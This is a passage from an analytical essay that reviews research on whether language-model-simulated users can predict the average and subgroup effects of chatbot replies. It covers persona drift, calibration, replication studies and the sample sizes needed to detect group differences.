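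Lin and colleagues test for drift by asking each simulated user, after the treatment, about something the treatment can't have changed, such as race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. If the answers differ between arms, the arms contain different people. They tried this with models from several companies, first in an opinion survey with leading statements and then in conversations with an assistant instructed to praise or criticise a book or film. They found substantial drift in most cases. Some of their control questions were about political views, which a leading statement might slightly change in real people too, but it couldn't change their race or citizenship. In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted at all. The researchers attribute this to a weaker ability to infer unstated facts, and if they are right, better models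 may drift more.

More detailed personas help only some of the time. Demographic details improved Gui and Toubia's predictions but didn't fix them. When they told simulated Coca-Cola buyers the price of a rival drink, the buyers bought only if Coca-Cola cost no more than the rival, which is far more calculating than real shoppers are. In another test, they increased the number of traits in the prompt from 14 to 30, adding traits such as risk aversion and personality scores. The error fell at first and then rose. In Lin and colleagues' survey, adding region, income, education and marital status made several models drift more. Adding answers to questions closely related to the treatment and the outcome reduced drift in many cases.

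Drift would distort a subgroup difference unless it were the same size in both groups, which is unlikely given how researchers write personas. A test set might give a suicidal user three paragraphs of history and the comparison user a single line, leaving the model to invent far more about the comparison user.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, including that the price is random and that the customer doesn't know this. With that prompt, the error fell for every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also asked the model to predict as an expert what a customer would do, instead of playing the customer, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. Fine-tuning on human answers helped more, cutting GPT-4o-mini's average error in the predicted chance of a purchase from 0.532 to 0.134. Describing the experiment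 in both training and testing lowered it to 0.113. These figures are averages over all customers for each product and price, so they don't show whether the errors shrank equally for, say, rich and poor customers.

### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations with more realistic answers also estimate treatment effects more accurately. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. One intervention informed people that 99% of climate scientists agree on the cause of warming, and another asked them to write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which participants could have up to eight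 trees planted.

Li and Ji simulated every participant with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompt described the person's age, gender, country, education, possessions and politics, among other things, and included the intervention if the person had received one. All outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 100. Li and Ji measured realism as the average distance between a simulated answer and the real person's answer, and the accuracy of effects as the distance between the simulated and the real average effect in each country.

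The language models' answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points, close to the 23.0 and 23.7 points of two ordinary regression models. Their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. Two methods can therefore give almost equally realistic answers while one has about twice the error in effects. The result doesn't mean that regression is better at predicting untried interventions, because Li and Ji fitted the regressions to data from people who had received each intervention, and the language models in this comparison were given no such data.

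Across countries, the rank correlation between error in answers and error in effects was 0.10, where 1 means the two rank countries identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. For GPT-4o-mini, Chile, China and Portugal were the only countries among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects. Two random lists of ten out of 62 would typically share one or two. Noise in the human data probably explains some of this weakness. Each country had only about 80 people per arm on average, so the effects measured in humans are uncertain, which pushes the correlation towards zero. The true relationship could be somewhat stronger, but a developer couldn't use how realistic the answers were to tell which countries' simulated effects to trust.

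Choosing a prompt for its realism usually increased the error in estimated effects. Li and Ji compared several prompts on the control group alone, as a developer would have to do before running an experiment. They then tested two in full. One added the real answers of six similar participants. It gave the most realistic answers with all three models, but it increased the error in effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. The other prompt had the model work out the person's values and sense of duty before answering. Its results for realism were mixed, but it reduced the error in effects in eight of the nine combinations.

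Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two other climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries. In both, the prompt about values gave the least realistic answers and the most accurate effect estimates. The prompt with six real answers improved both realism and accuracy in the 12-country experiment, so selecting for realism doesn't always make the estimates less accurate, but realism is a poor guide to their accuracy.

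The supplementary results by group are the most direct evidence on subgroup differences. Claude 3 Haiku's answers were 1.2 points closer to the truth for people who placed themselves high on the social ladder than for those who placed themselves low, but its simulated effects were 3.9 points further off for the high-status group. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed a smaller reversal of the same kind. Claude's error in effects was also 9.4 points larger for the political right than for the left. An accurate subgroup difference requires d_g to be the same in both groups, in which case these gaps would appear only through noise in the human figures. The reversal by status also means that a developer can't correct a group's simulated effects simply by making that group's answers more realistic.

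Li and Ji attribute this to the models inferring what people do from what they think. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with planting trees. The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation and 0.75 with the prompt about values. When the researchers rewrote three interventions to argue the opposite case, the simulated attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but tree planting changed erratically. Much of the harm that worries chatbot developers is also behaviour, such as stopping a medicine or skipping meals, so a simulated user who reports the right feelings about a reply could still be a bad guide to what real users would do.

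All three models are small and old, none was fine-tuned for the task, and every experiment was about climate change. A current model might well simulate effects with much smaller errors. Developers would still have to measure those errors directly, because they can't infer them from how realistic the answers are.

### Simulated answers as surrogates

Simulated answers can be quite wrong and still be useful if researchers know how to translate them into real ones. Similarly, a medical trial may measure blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, the outcome that matters, because strokes take years to appear. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), written by three Spotify employees, applies the theory of surrogates to language models. An A/B test is what companies call a randomised comparison of two versions of a product.

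Their method starts with people for whom researchers have both a real outcome Y and a simulated one Y*. From these people they learn a calibration function μ(x, y*), the average real outcome among people with traits x whose simulated outcome is y*. They then apply it to simulated users for whom no human data exist:

average effect = E[μ(X, Y*) | treated] − E[μ(X, Y*) | untreated]

This is correct under two conditions. The first is surrogacy, which means that once the traits and the simulated outcome are known, also knowing the person's arm doesn't help predict the real outcome (Y ⊥ W | X, Y*, where W is the arm). Suppose a flattering reply and a frank one both leave the same simulated user with a mood of 60, while real users end up at 40 after the flattery and 55 after the frankness. Surrogacy fails here because no single conversion of 60 can give both 40 and 55. In Persson and colleagues'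 computer simulations, each point of effect that bypassed the simulated outcome added about 0.4 points of error to the final estimate.

The other condition, comparability, is that the translation is the same for the human sample and the simulated one. The simulated users also have to stay within the range of traits and answers that the human sample covers, because μ is only a guess outside that range.

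Together these conditions are weaker than requiring simulated answers to match real ones. In an archive of thousands of A/B tests in which the website Upworthy tried different headlines on its readers, the raw model output recovered only 39% of the human effect, and a flexible calibration closed the gap. If the shortfall were proportionally the same in every group, the ranking of groups would be unchanged even without calibration, but we can't tell from the overall figure whether it was.

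Persson and colleagues focus on the average effect, but their proof establishes the result for each combination of traits before averaging. The same two conditions therefore also yield subgroup effects, provided that group membership is one of the traits in X. Estimating these effects requires human data from every group. For example, a simulation might predict an effect of −4 in both groups A and B when the true effect is −2 in A and −8 in B. Calibrating each group separately would multiply the prediction by 0.5 for A and by 2 for B. A single calibration for everyone might multiply both by 1.25, giving −5 in each group. If the groups are the same size, the average of −5 is correct, but the calibrated predictions no longer show the true 6-point difference between the groups.

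Randomness in the model's answers can create a false difference in much the same way. A model may give a different answer each time it plays the same person, and Persson and colleagues show that calibrating on one noisy answer per person shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. In the simplest case, the estimate is the true effect multiplied by

R = signal / (signal + noise)

where the signal is the variation in the model's average answer among people with the same traits, and the noise is the variation between repeated answers for one person. If R is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, a true effect of −4 in both groups turns into −3.6 in A and −2 in B, and A appears to suffer more. This problem at least has a cheap solution, which is to run each simulated user many times and average the answers.

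Surrogacy is harder to ensure. When human results exist for past treatments, researchers can check whether the calibrated predictions match the real average in each arm. A mismatch shows that surrogacy has failed, but a match doesn't show that it will hold for the next treatment. In Persson and colleagues' words, testing on language models is "correct only by assumption", whereas testing on people is correct by design. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary of the work for engineers, adds that the conditions become less plausible the further a new treatment is from past experiments. A new Upworthy headline resembles thousands already in the archive, but there are hardly any past experiments on replies that encourage someone's delusions, because researchers can't ethically run them.

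## How well simulations predict averages and subgroup differences

Several research teams have given simulated users experiments that real people had already completed, then compared the predicted effects with the measured ones. A developer can't make this comparison for people in crisis. The simulations predicted the direction and rank order of average effects fairly well. They predicted subgroup differences badly, though some scoring methods hide this.

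### Average effects

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They posted a preprint in 2024, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. According to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4 received descriptions of hypothetical respondents, the experimental messages and the survey questions, and estimated how those people would answer.

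In the preprint, predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.85. In the published version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Correlations were also high for studies not yet published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain those correlations. A second collection contained 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments side by side). Correlations there were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

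GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at judging their size. According to Bickley, it predicted effects around twice as big as the real ones. Combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

In one test directly about harm, Ashokkumar and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could pick out social media content likely to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley worries about misuse, since a model that refuses to write an anti-vaccination message might still identify the most effective of several existing ones. A developer could use the same ability to find which of several chatbot replies is most harmful, but only for readers on average.

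Other tests of average effects support the same conclusion. In *Can AI replace human subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 psychology experiments. These included 618 main effects, each the average effect of one thing the experimenters varied. According to a summary in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 recovered 76% of them in the preprint, but with distorted sizes. The same summary reports that Chen and colleagues predicted the results of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy.

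In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate three experiments on foreign-policy judgement. In one, people chose how to respond to an epidemic, with the options described by either lives saved or lives lost. Another varied the number of deaths in a damaging military event and asked people whether the event was deliberate. The third presented the same proposal under different authors' names. Among the 760 people who decided alone, the wording about lives and the number of deaths had clear effects, but the author's name did not.

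Simulated participants with detailed personas reproduced all three results. Without personas, GPT-4o reproduced the first two, but its responses also changed with the author's name. Zhu and colleagues then had the simulated participants discuss the tasks in groups, as other human participants had done. Five of the six group effects were in the same direction as the human ones.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, but Park and colleagues used a current one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Their 1,052 participants and the participants' simulated twins took part in five published experiments. One tested how perceived intent affects blame, and another tested how fairness affects people's feelings. The researchers measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two conditions divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The human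 effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.90.

Twins whose prompts included both an interview and survey answers produced effects that correlated at 0.92 with the human effects. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only five experiments, and by the standard formula the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to above 0.99.

The interview twins overstated the size of the human effects by a median factor of 4.9, and twins with only demographic details overstated it by 8.2. Slightly more than a third of the interview twins' exaggeration arose because their answers varied too little within each condition, and a smaller standard deviation makes the effect size d larger. For the four experiments with clear human effects, a researcher who relied on the interview twins' effects would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition but would need 21 to 145 to detect the real effects.

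Using a newer model didn't reduce the exaggeration. Interview twins built with Opus 5.5 overstated effects by a median factor of 5.2, compared with 3.3 for the GPT-4o interview twins that Park and colleagues originally built. Opus 5.5 was better at ranking the effects, with a correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o.

In the fifth experiment, the human effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Twins given only demographic details showed a clear positive effect of 0.23, and twins given only survey answers showed a clear negative effect of −0.16. Twins with interviews in their prompts showed no clear effect, matching the human result.

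### Differences between groups

The same four projects also tested whether simulations predict how effects vary, and the results are much weaker.

| Test | Average effects | Differences in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ashokkumar and colleagues (preprint) | Correlation 0.85 | Correlation −0.01 by gender, 0.16 by ethnicity, −0.03 by party |
| Cui and colleagues (preprint) | 76% recovered | 47% of interactions recovered |
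| Park and colleagues, twins with interviews and surveys | Correlation 0.92 | Correlation 0.26 |
| Zhu and colleagues, people deciding alone | 3 of 3 results matched | 0 of 6 clear differences found |

In the Ashokkumar preprint, the raw correlations for gender and party are about what random guesses would give. Noise in the human data partly explains this, as in Li and Ji's comparison of countries. If only a tenth of the variation in the measured differences were real and the rest were sampling error, even a perfect simulation would correlate with the measured differences at only √0.1, or about 0.32.

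After a correction for this noise, the preprint's correlations are 0.17 for gender, 0.55 for ethnicity and 0.41 for party. The ethnicity result is somewhat encouraging because the raw correlation was also positive. The party result is harder to trust because the raw correlation was −0.03. The textbook correction divides the raw correlation by a positive number, which can't change its sign, so the corrected figure must depend on further statistical assumptions. Even a true correlation of 0.55 would leave about 70% of the variation in the differences unexplained.

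The 47% from Cui and colleagues covers interactions in general, not only subgroup differences. An interaction exists whenever the effect of one thing depends on another, and psychologists often vary both things themselves rather than comparing groups of people. For example, an apology might restore trust after an accident but not after a deliberate insult, whoever receives it. GPT-4 could predict such interactions well and still predict differences between teenagers and adults poorly, or the reverse. In either case, 47% is a low rate. If recovering an interaction means getting its direction right, a simulator that always reported an interaction and picked the direction at random would recover half of the real ones.

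### Accurate within every group

The Ashokkumar preprint also found similar accuracy within each group. Predicted effects on women tracked the measured effects about as well as predicted effects on men did. A simulation that predicts the same effects for everyone can also get this result, so it doesn't show that the model can predict how the groups differ.

Take four chatbot replies that affect adults and teenagers differently, and a simulation that predicts the same effect for both groups:

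| Reply | Effect on adults | Effect on teenagers | Teenagers minus adults | Predicted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +6 | +2 | +5 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| C | −3 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| D | −6 | −8 | −2 | −7 |

The predictions correlate at 0.98 with the effects on adults and 0.99 with the effects on teenagers. Checking each group separately would suggest that the simulation works for both. Yet it predicts no difference between the groups for any reply, so it can't reveal that B and D are worse for teenagers than for adults, while A and C are better for them. It also misses that B slightly helps adults but makes teenagers worse off.

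The scores are high because the replies differ from one another far more than the groups do. Let s be the standard deviation of the average effects across replies, and h the standard deviation of the subgroup differences. Assume two groups of equal size, and subgroup differences that are unrelated to the average effects. A simulation that predicts every average perfectly and assigns it to both groups will then have, within each group, a correlation of

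r = s / √(s² + h²/4)

If the subgroup differences vary as much as the average effects do (h = s), the correlation is still 0.89. If they vary twice as much, it is 0.71, which many researchers would call strong. Testing a wide range of treatments makes s larger, so a high score is easier to get. A collection of 70 experiments on different subjects probably has a wide range.

The published study found that the model did broadly well across demographic groups, although, as Bickley notes, some differences in accuracy favoured white and Republican samples. These gaps are a warning that the errors may differ between groups. But even if a simulation were equally accurate for every group, as the one in the example with four replies roughly is for adults and teenagers, the differences it predicts between groups could still be wrong.

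Researchers can check for this by replacing each group's predicted effects with the predicted effects for everyone, then scoring the predictions again. If the correlations within groups barely fall, the simulation's portrayal of each group contributed little to them. A more direct test is to correlate the predicted differences between groups with the measured ones, as the preprint did for gender, ethnicity and party.

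### Thirty differences among 1,052 people

Park and colleagues published the most detailed results on subgroup differences. They reanalysed each of their five experiments, comparing six pairs of groups: liberals and conservatives, Democrats and Republicans, women and men, white and non-white participants, people under 45 and those 45 or over, and people with and without a bachelor's degree. For each pair in each experiment, they subtracted one group's Cohen's d from the other's, which gave 30 subgroup differences. They called a difference reliable if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

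Only two of the 30 human differences met that standard, and chance alone would produce about 1.5. In an experiment by Halevy and Halali, the effect on women was 0.26 smaller than the effect on men, against an overall effect of 0.90. In one by Schilke and colleagues, the effect on people with a bachelor's degree was 0.25 larger than the effect on people without one, against an overall effect of 0.33. Both confidence intervals came within 0.01 of including zero, so either difference may be due to chance.

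The table gives results for five kinds of twin run on Claude Opus 5.5 and for two fine-tuned models. A difference is "reported" if its confidence interval in the simulation excludes zero, and "unmatched" if it is reported but has no reliable counterpart among people.

| Simulation | Correlation with human differences | Right direction on reliable human differences | Reported | Unmatched | Median size relative to people |
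|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | −0.06 | 1 of 1 | 12 | 12 | 5.5 times |
| Self-written paragraph | 0.01 | 1 of 2 | 10 | 9 | 2.7 times |
| Survey answers | 0.08 | 1 of 2 | 9 | 8 | 2.8 times |
| Interview | 0.28 | 1 of 2 | 10 | 8 | 2.3 times |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.26 | 1 of 2 | 12 | 11 | 2.1 times |
| Fine-tuned, demographics | 0.27 | 1 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.0 times |
| Fine-tuned, interview and survey answers | 0.43 | 2 of 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.7 times |

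The demographic twins had the worst record. Their prompts contained age, sex, race, party and ideology, much like an ordinary persona prompt. They showed 12 differences between groups, none of which appeared reliably in people, so a developer who relied on them would have had 12 apparent vulnerabilities to investigate without support from the human data. Their differences were also typically 5.5 times as large as those in people.

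Prompting with a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves, rather than a list of demographics, halved the exaggeration but left the correlation near zero. Nine of the ten reported differences were unmatched. Twins built from survey answers did little better, with eight of nine unmatched. They predicted individuals' answers to other survey questions much more accurately than the demographic twins did (69.3% versus 60.4%), but they were barely better at predicting which group would react more strongly to an experiment.

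The interview twins had the highest correlation of the five prompted kinds, at 0.28. They showed ten differences, eight of which matched no reliable human difference, so the other two must be the two reliable human differences. The twins got the direction right for only one of these and showed the other backwards with statistical confidence. In a harm evaluation, that kind of error would lead a developer to protect the wrong group.

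Adding survey answers to the interview raised accuracy on individual answers to 72.8%, the best of the five, but it didn't improve predictions of subgroup differences. The correlation was 0.26, and the twins didn't match 11 of the 12 reported differences. With 30 data points, a correlation must be at least about 0.36 for the usual test to distinguish it from zero, and none of the prompted twins reached that.

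Some of the simulated differences that didn't appear in the human data could be real. Park and colleagues note that their human groups may have been too small to detect them, so the simulations may be more accurate than they appear. But it would be rash to assume this, because where the demographic and interview twins disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the typical simulated difference was at least twice as large as the human one.

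The choice of Cohen's d also affects these figures. For example, if a message moves two groups by 5 points each, but individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 20 in the other, d is 0.5 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. A subgroup difference appears although both groups moved equally far. A model that simulates one group as more uniform than it really is can create such a difference even if it predicts the average shift in each group correctly. A harm evaluation that used d would also need to report the effects in points of wellbeing.

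### Fine-tuning on people's own answers

The two fine-tuned models in the table are versions of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights. Park and colleagues trained them on some participants' answers and tested them on others, rotating through five parts of the sample so that every participant was used for testing. The training data included answers to the same five experiments, so the models had already learned from other people's reactions to a message before predicting a new person's reaction to it.

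The version given each person's interview and survey answers came closest to the human results. It got the direction right for both reliable differences, and its correlation of 0.43 was the only one in the table that was statistically significant by the usual test. However, that test assumes 30 independent pieces of evidence. The same people appear in all six groupings, and the split by ideology largely repeats the split by party, so the evidence is weaker than the test assumes. The correlation is also not reliably higher than the interview twins' 0.28, and five of the six differences this version reported had no match in the human results.

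The simulated average effects were the right size overall, with a median ratio of 1.0 to the human effects, but some were far off. The simulation predicted twice the human effect in the experiment on intent and blame, and no effect in the one on fairness.

Fine-tuning the other version, which had only demographic details, erased three of the four clear average effects and typically shrank the subgroup differences to almost nothing. The remaining differences were weakly correlated with the human ones (0.27), but they were too small to help decide which group to protect. Fine-tuning helped when the model also had detailed information about each person.

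The better model is hard to apply to harmful outputs because it was trained directly on the sample's own experimental answers. Park and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, it is no longer generalising to new studies. To build an equivalent for a reply that encourages self-harm, a developer would need to know how hundreds of people had already reacted to it. With that information, the developer could calculate many of the subgroup effects without a simulation.

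Kolluri and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on new studies, which is closer to what a developer needs. Their strongest model, trained on past experiments, produced predictions that were 36% more aligned with the distribution of human answers in those studies, so what a model learns from one set of experiments can carry over to another. But as Li and Ji found with their climate experiments, predicting answers more accurately doesn't guarantee predicting effects more accurately. The 36% gain also doesn't establish that the model predicted subgroup differences better.

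### When "no difference" is the best guess

Zhu and colleagues tested whether experimental effects varied with people's demographic traits, attitudes and personality, using 108 combinations of an experiment and a trait. They classified each combination as showing a clear positive interaction, a clear negative one or neither, first for the human participants and then for the simulated ones. The two classifications matched in 91 combinations (84.3%).

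That sounds like success, but every match was a case where neither people nor simulations showed a clear difference:

| | Simulation shows a difference | Simulation shows none |
|---|---|---|
| People show a difference | 0 | 6 |
| People show none | 11 | 91 |

People showed no clear difference in 102 of the 108 combinations. A program that always output "no difference" would therefore match the human results in 102 combinations (94.4%), 11 more than GPT-4o, but it could never identify a vulnerable group.

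Zhu and colleagues state that all 91 matches are shared null results and that the data don't support any claim that GPT-4o can recover real variation in effects. They also compared how people's traits relate to their answers in general, and there the classifications matched only 70.6% of the time. The researchers warn against ranking the two percentages. The match rate for effects could be higher because GPT-4o is better at predicting who reacts than who holds which opinion, but it could equally be higher because there were more null results to agree on.

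This comparison also had little chance of showing that GPT-4o can predict subgroup differences, even if it can, so the zero in the table doesn't prove that it can't. With 108 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce between five and six apparent differences, so most or all of the six in the human data may not be real. And if the simulation's 11 differences had been scattered at random across the tests, they would have missed all six about half the time.

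The same scoring method gives absurd results on the data from Park and colleagues. Always answering "no difference" would match 28 of their 30 human results. The fine-tuned model given only demographic details, which erased most effects, would match 27 or 28. The fine-tuned model given interviews and survey answers would match 24, and the prompted interview twins would match 21. The method therefore ranks a simulation that detects almost no differences above the model that got both reliable differences in the right direction.

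Such a score can easily mislead a developer, because "no difference" is also the convenient answer. If simulated and real users agreed in 84% of comparisons, treating all groups alike would seem justified. Two other measures are more informative. The first is the share of real differences that the simulation finds, and the second is the share of its reported differences that are real. A simulator can't improve either one by reporting no differences. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the first share is 0 of 6 and the second is 0 of 11. For the interview twins, they are 1 of 2 and 1 of 10, counting a difference as found only if its direction is right. All four shares are uncertain because the counts are small.

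### Choosing between messages and choosing between people

Simulations have a solid record of predicting average effects. Zhu and colleagues recommend using them to decide which treatments are worth testing on human groups. Bickley similarly sees a role for them alongside pilot studies, where they could help researchers assign scarce human participants to the most promising comparisons.

This supports using simulated respondents to rank a large set of chatbot replies by their likely average effect. An AI developer with 200 candidate replies to a message about loneliness could send the 20 ranked worst for human review. The exaggerated effect sizes wouldn't matter much because the developer needs only the order. The evidence comes mainly from short texts and survey answers, so it is weaker for long conversations and effects that develop over weeks.

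It doesn't support using the same simulation to decide whether a reply is worse for teenagers or for adults. Zhu and colleagues describe how a simulation might correctly predict that describing a choice in terms of losses makes people take more risks on average, yet miss which people are most sensitive to the wording. A reply that harms one group badly and slightly helps everyone else could rank near the middle of the 200 replies and never reach a human reviewer.

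Optimists also argue that large subgroup differences may be rare. If most messages affect most groups alike, the average effect is a good estimate for everyone, and a simulation that ignores groups loses little accuracy. The human results in these studies are consistent with that. But the studies mostly compared demographic and political groups, and none compared people in a mental health crisis with people who were well. The experiments also used material that researchers could safely show to anyone.

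## How much people differ in their responses, and what it takes to detect it

A simulation that treats all groups alike is wrong only if the groups respond differently. In most survey experiments, groups seem to respond in much the same way, which partly explains why simulated subgroup differences have so rarely matched human ones. But those experiments were too small to detect many of the differences that matter for harm, and reading one message in a survey is unlike talking to a chatbot for weeks.

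### Similar effects across groups

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, reanalysed 27 survey experiments that researchers had run twice, once on a nationally representative American sample and once on workers from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for money. The people in these two kinds of sample are quite different, yet earlier work had found similar average effects in both. Either everyone responds in roughly the same way, or people respond differently but in ways unrelated to who joins the website. To find out which, Coppock and colleagues estimated each experiment's effect within as many as 16 groups, defined by age, education, gender, race, party and ideology.

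The paper reports 101,745 survey responses. *Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* explains that this total counts some survey waves several times and that the analyses use 69,599 observations. The estimates and conclusions don't change.

In every group, experiments with large effects in the first run tended to have large effects in the second. The slope relating the two sets of effects was between 0.71 and 1.01 for every group, where 1 would be perfect correspondence. The two runs differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, more than chance would produce, but they never showed clear effects in opposite directions. Within any one experiment, however, the groups that responded most in the first run mostly did not respond most in the second. The groups' effects were so close to the experiment's average that their order was largely noise.

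Simulations show the same pattern, but this comparison was between two samples of people. In experiments like these, a simulation that fails to predict subgroup differences may therefore be doing about as well as a second sample of people would. A simulation that produces a dozen differences where people show none is still wrong.

Similarly, in the preprint by Ashokkumar and colleagues, 6.3% of the experimental effects differed by gender, 7.2% by ethnicity and 15.4% by party. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 5%, so only the figure for party is clearly above chance.

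These percentages don't show how many effects really differ. If π is the share that do, and power is the chance that a study detects a real difference, then

share significant = 0.05 × (1 − π) + power × π

The 6.3% for gender implies that about 2% of effects really differ between men and women if the tests had 80% power, and 26% if they had 10% power. It is therefore compatible with a few large differences or many small ones.

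In the blog post *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman made a related objection to the claim that varying effects are rare. He wrote that all treatment effects vary, so the useful question is how much. Coppock and colleagues accept that larger samples would reveal more variation, but argue that differences that take such large samples to detect can't be large. That argument is reasonable for two groups of similar size, but much less reassuring when one group is small, because even a large difference is then hard to detect.

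### The cost of detecting a difference

Take an outcome with a standard deviation of 1, and N people divided equally between two arms. The average in each arm has a variance of 2/N. Subtracting one average from the other adds the variances, so

standard error of the average effect = √(2/N + 2/N) = 2/√N

Now divide the same people into two equal groups. Each group's effect comes from only N/2 people, so its variance is 8/N, and

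standard error of the subgroup difference = √(8/N + 8/N) = 4/√N

With the same number of people, the difference between groups has twice the standard error of the average effect, and the difference is usually smaller. Suppose it is half the size of the average effect. To detect it with M people as reliably as the average effect with N people, researchers need 4/√M to be half of 2/√N, which gives M = 16N. If 500 people are enough to detect the average effect, researchers need 8,000 to detect the difference.

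Unequal groups make this worse. If one group is a share p of the sample, the standard error of the difference between that group and everyone else is

2/√(N × p × (1 − p))

For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the outcome.

| What the trial estimates | Standard error with 1,000 people | Detectable with 80% power | People needed to detect 0.2 |
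|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.06 | 0.18 | 784 |
| Difference between two halves | 0.13 | 0.35 | 3,136 |
| Difference between 10% and the rest | 0.21 | 0.59 | 8,711 |
| Difference between 1% and the rest | 0.64 | 1.78 | about 79,000 |

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium. A trial with 1,000 people can detect a small average effect, but it has about a one-in-three chance of missing a medium-sized difference in effect between a group that makes up a tenth of the participants and everyone else.

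Researchers can reduce the total number of participants they need by recruiting more of the rare group. If half the participants come from the 10% group, the number needed to detect a difference of 0.2 falls from 8,711 to 3,136, although 1,568 of them must now belong to that group. Researchers can also measure the outcome before the trial and adjust for it. If earlier scores correlate at 0.8 with later ones, this adjustment removes 64% of the variance and reduces the number needed from 3,136 to about 1,130. Researchers commonly make this adjustment in chatbot trials because loneliness and wellbeing are fairly stable from one month to the next.

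### False alarms

A researcher who compares enough groups will probably find a significant difference even if none is real. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Correcting for the number of comparisons prevents most of these false positives but makes real differences harder to detect.

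Small samples exaggerate the differences that reach significance. For the 10% group in a trial of 1,000 people, an estimate has to exceed 0.41 in either direction to be significant. If the true difference is 0.1, every significant estimate is at least four times the true size, and some will have the wrong sign. A simulation that correctly predicted 0.1 would look badly wrong compared with those estimates.

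Correcting a correlation between simulated and human differences for this noise is also error-prone. The textbook correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variance in the human estimates that reflects real differences. To estimate that share, analysts subtract the expected noise variance from the total variance. When real differences are small, these two variances are nearly equal, so a small error in either can change the corrected correlation a lot.

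Suppose each of 100 experiments compares two halves of a 1,000-person sample. The noise variance is 0.016. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, their variance is 0.0025, and the total is 0.0185. The estimate of that total is typically off by about 0.0026, so the estimated real variance could easily be zero or twice its true value. Correcting for noise raises a raw correlation of 0.10 to 0.20 if the estimated real variance is 0.0051, and to 0.57 if it is 0.0005. The raw correlation is itself uncertain by about 0.1, and the correction multiplies that uncertainty. A corrected figure such as the preprint's 0.55 for ethnicity therefore needs a wide margin of error.

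### Four weeks with a chatbot

Coppock and colleagues varied the participants in each experiment but kept the treatment, outcome and setting the same. Their results don't show whether people also respond alike to other treatments. In a survey experiment, everyone in an arm sees the same text once, while a chatbot replies differently to each person, and people can come back every day or leave.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the longest experiments on this, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In the revised version of the paper, these conditions had no significant effects on loneliness,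 time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots for longer.

The first version reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users, after controlling for daily use. But the assigned condition affected how long people talked, with averages of 4.35 minutes a day for text and 6.16 for the engaging voice. Five minutes a day was therefore above average for text but below average for the engaging voice, so comparing people with equal use compares fairly keen text users with fairly reluctant engaging-voice users and loses the benefit of randomisation.

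The first version also reported that participants with stronger tendencies towards attachment ended the month lonelier, as did those who avoided their own emotions. These correlations are exploratory, and *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that nobody in the trial abstained from using a chatbot. The same people might have become lonelier without ChatGPT.

Comparing randomly assigned conditions gives better evidence. People who started with high emotional dependence ended less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. But Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, when the voice could already have affected it. They also examined several outcomes, conditions and starting states, so some of the significant interactions could be false positives.

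### What one conversation misses

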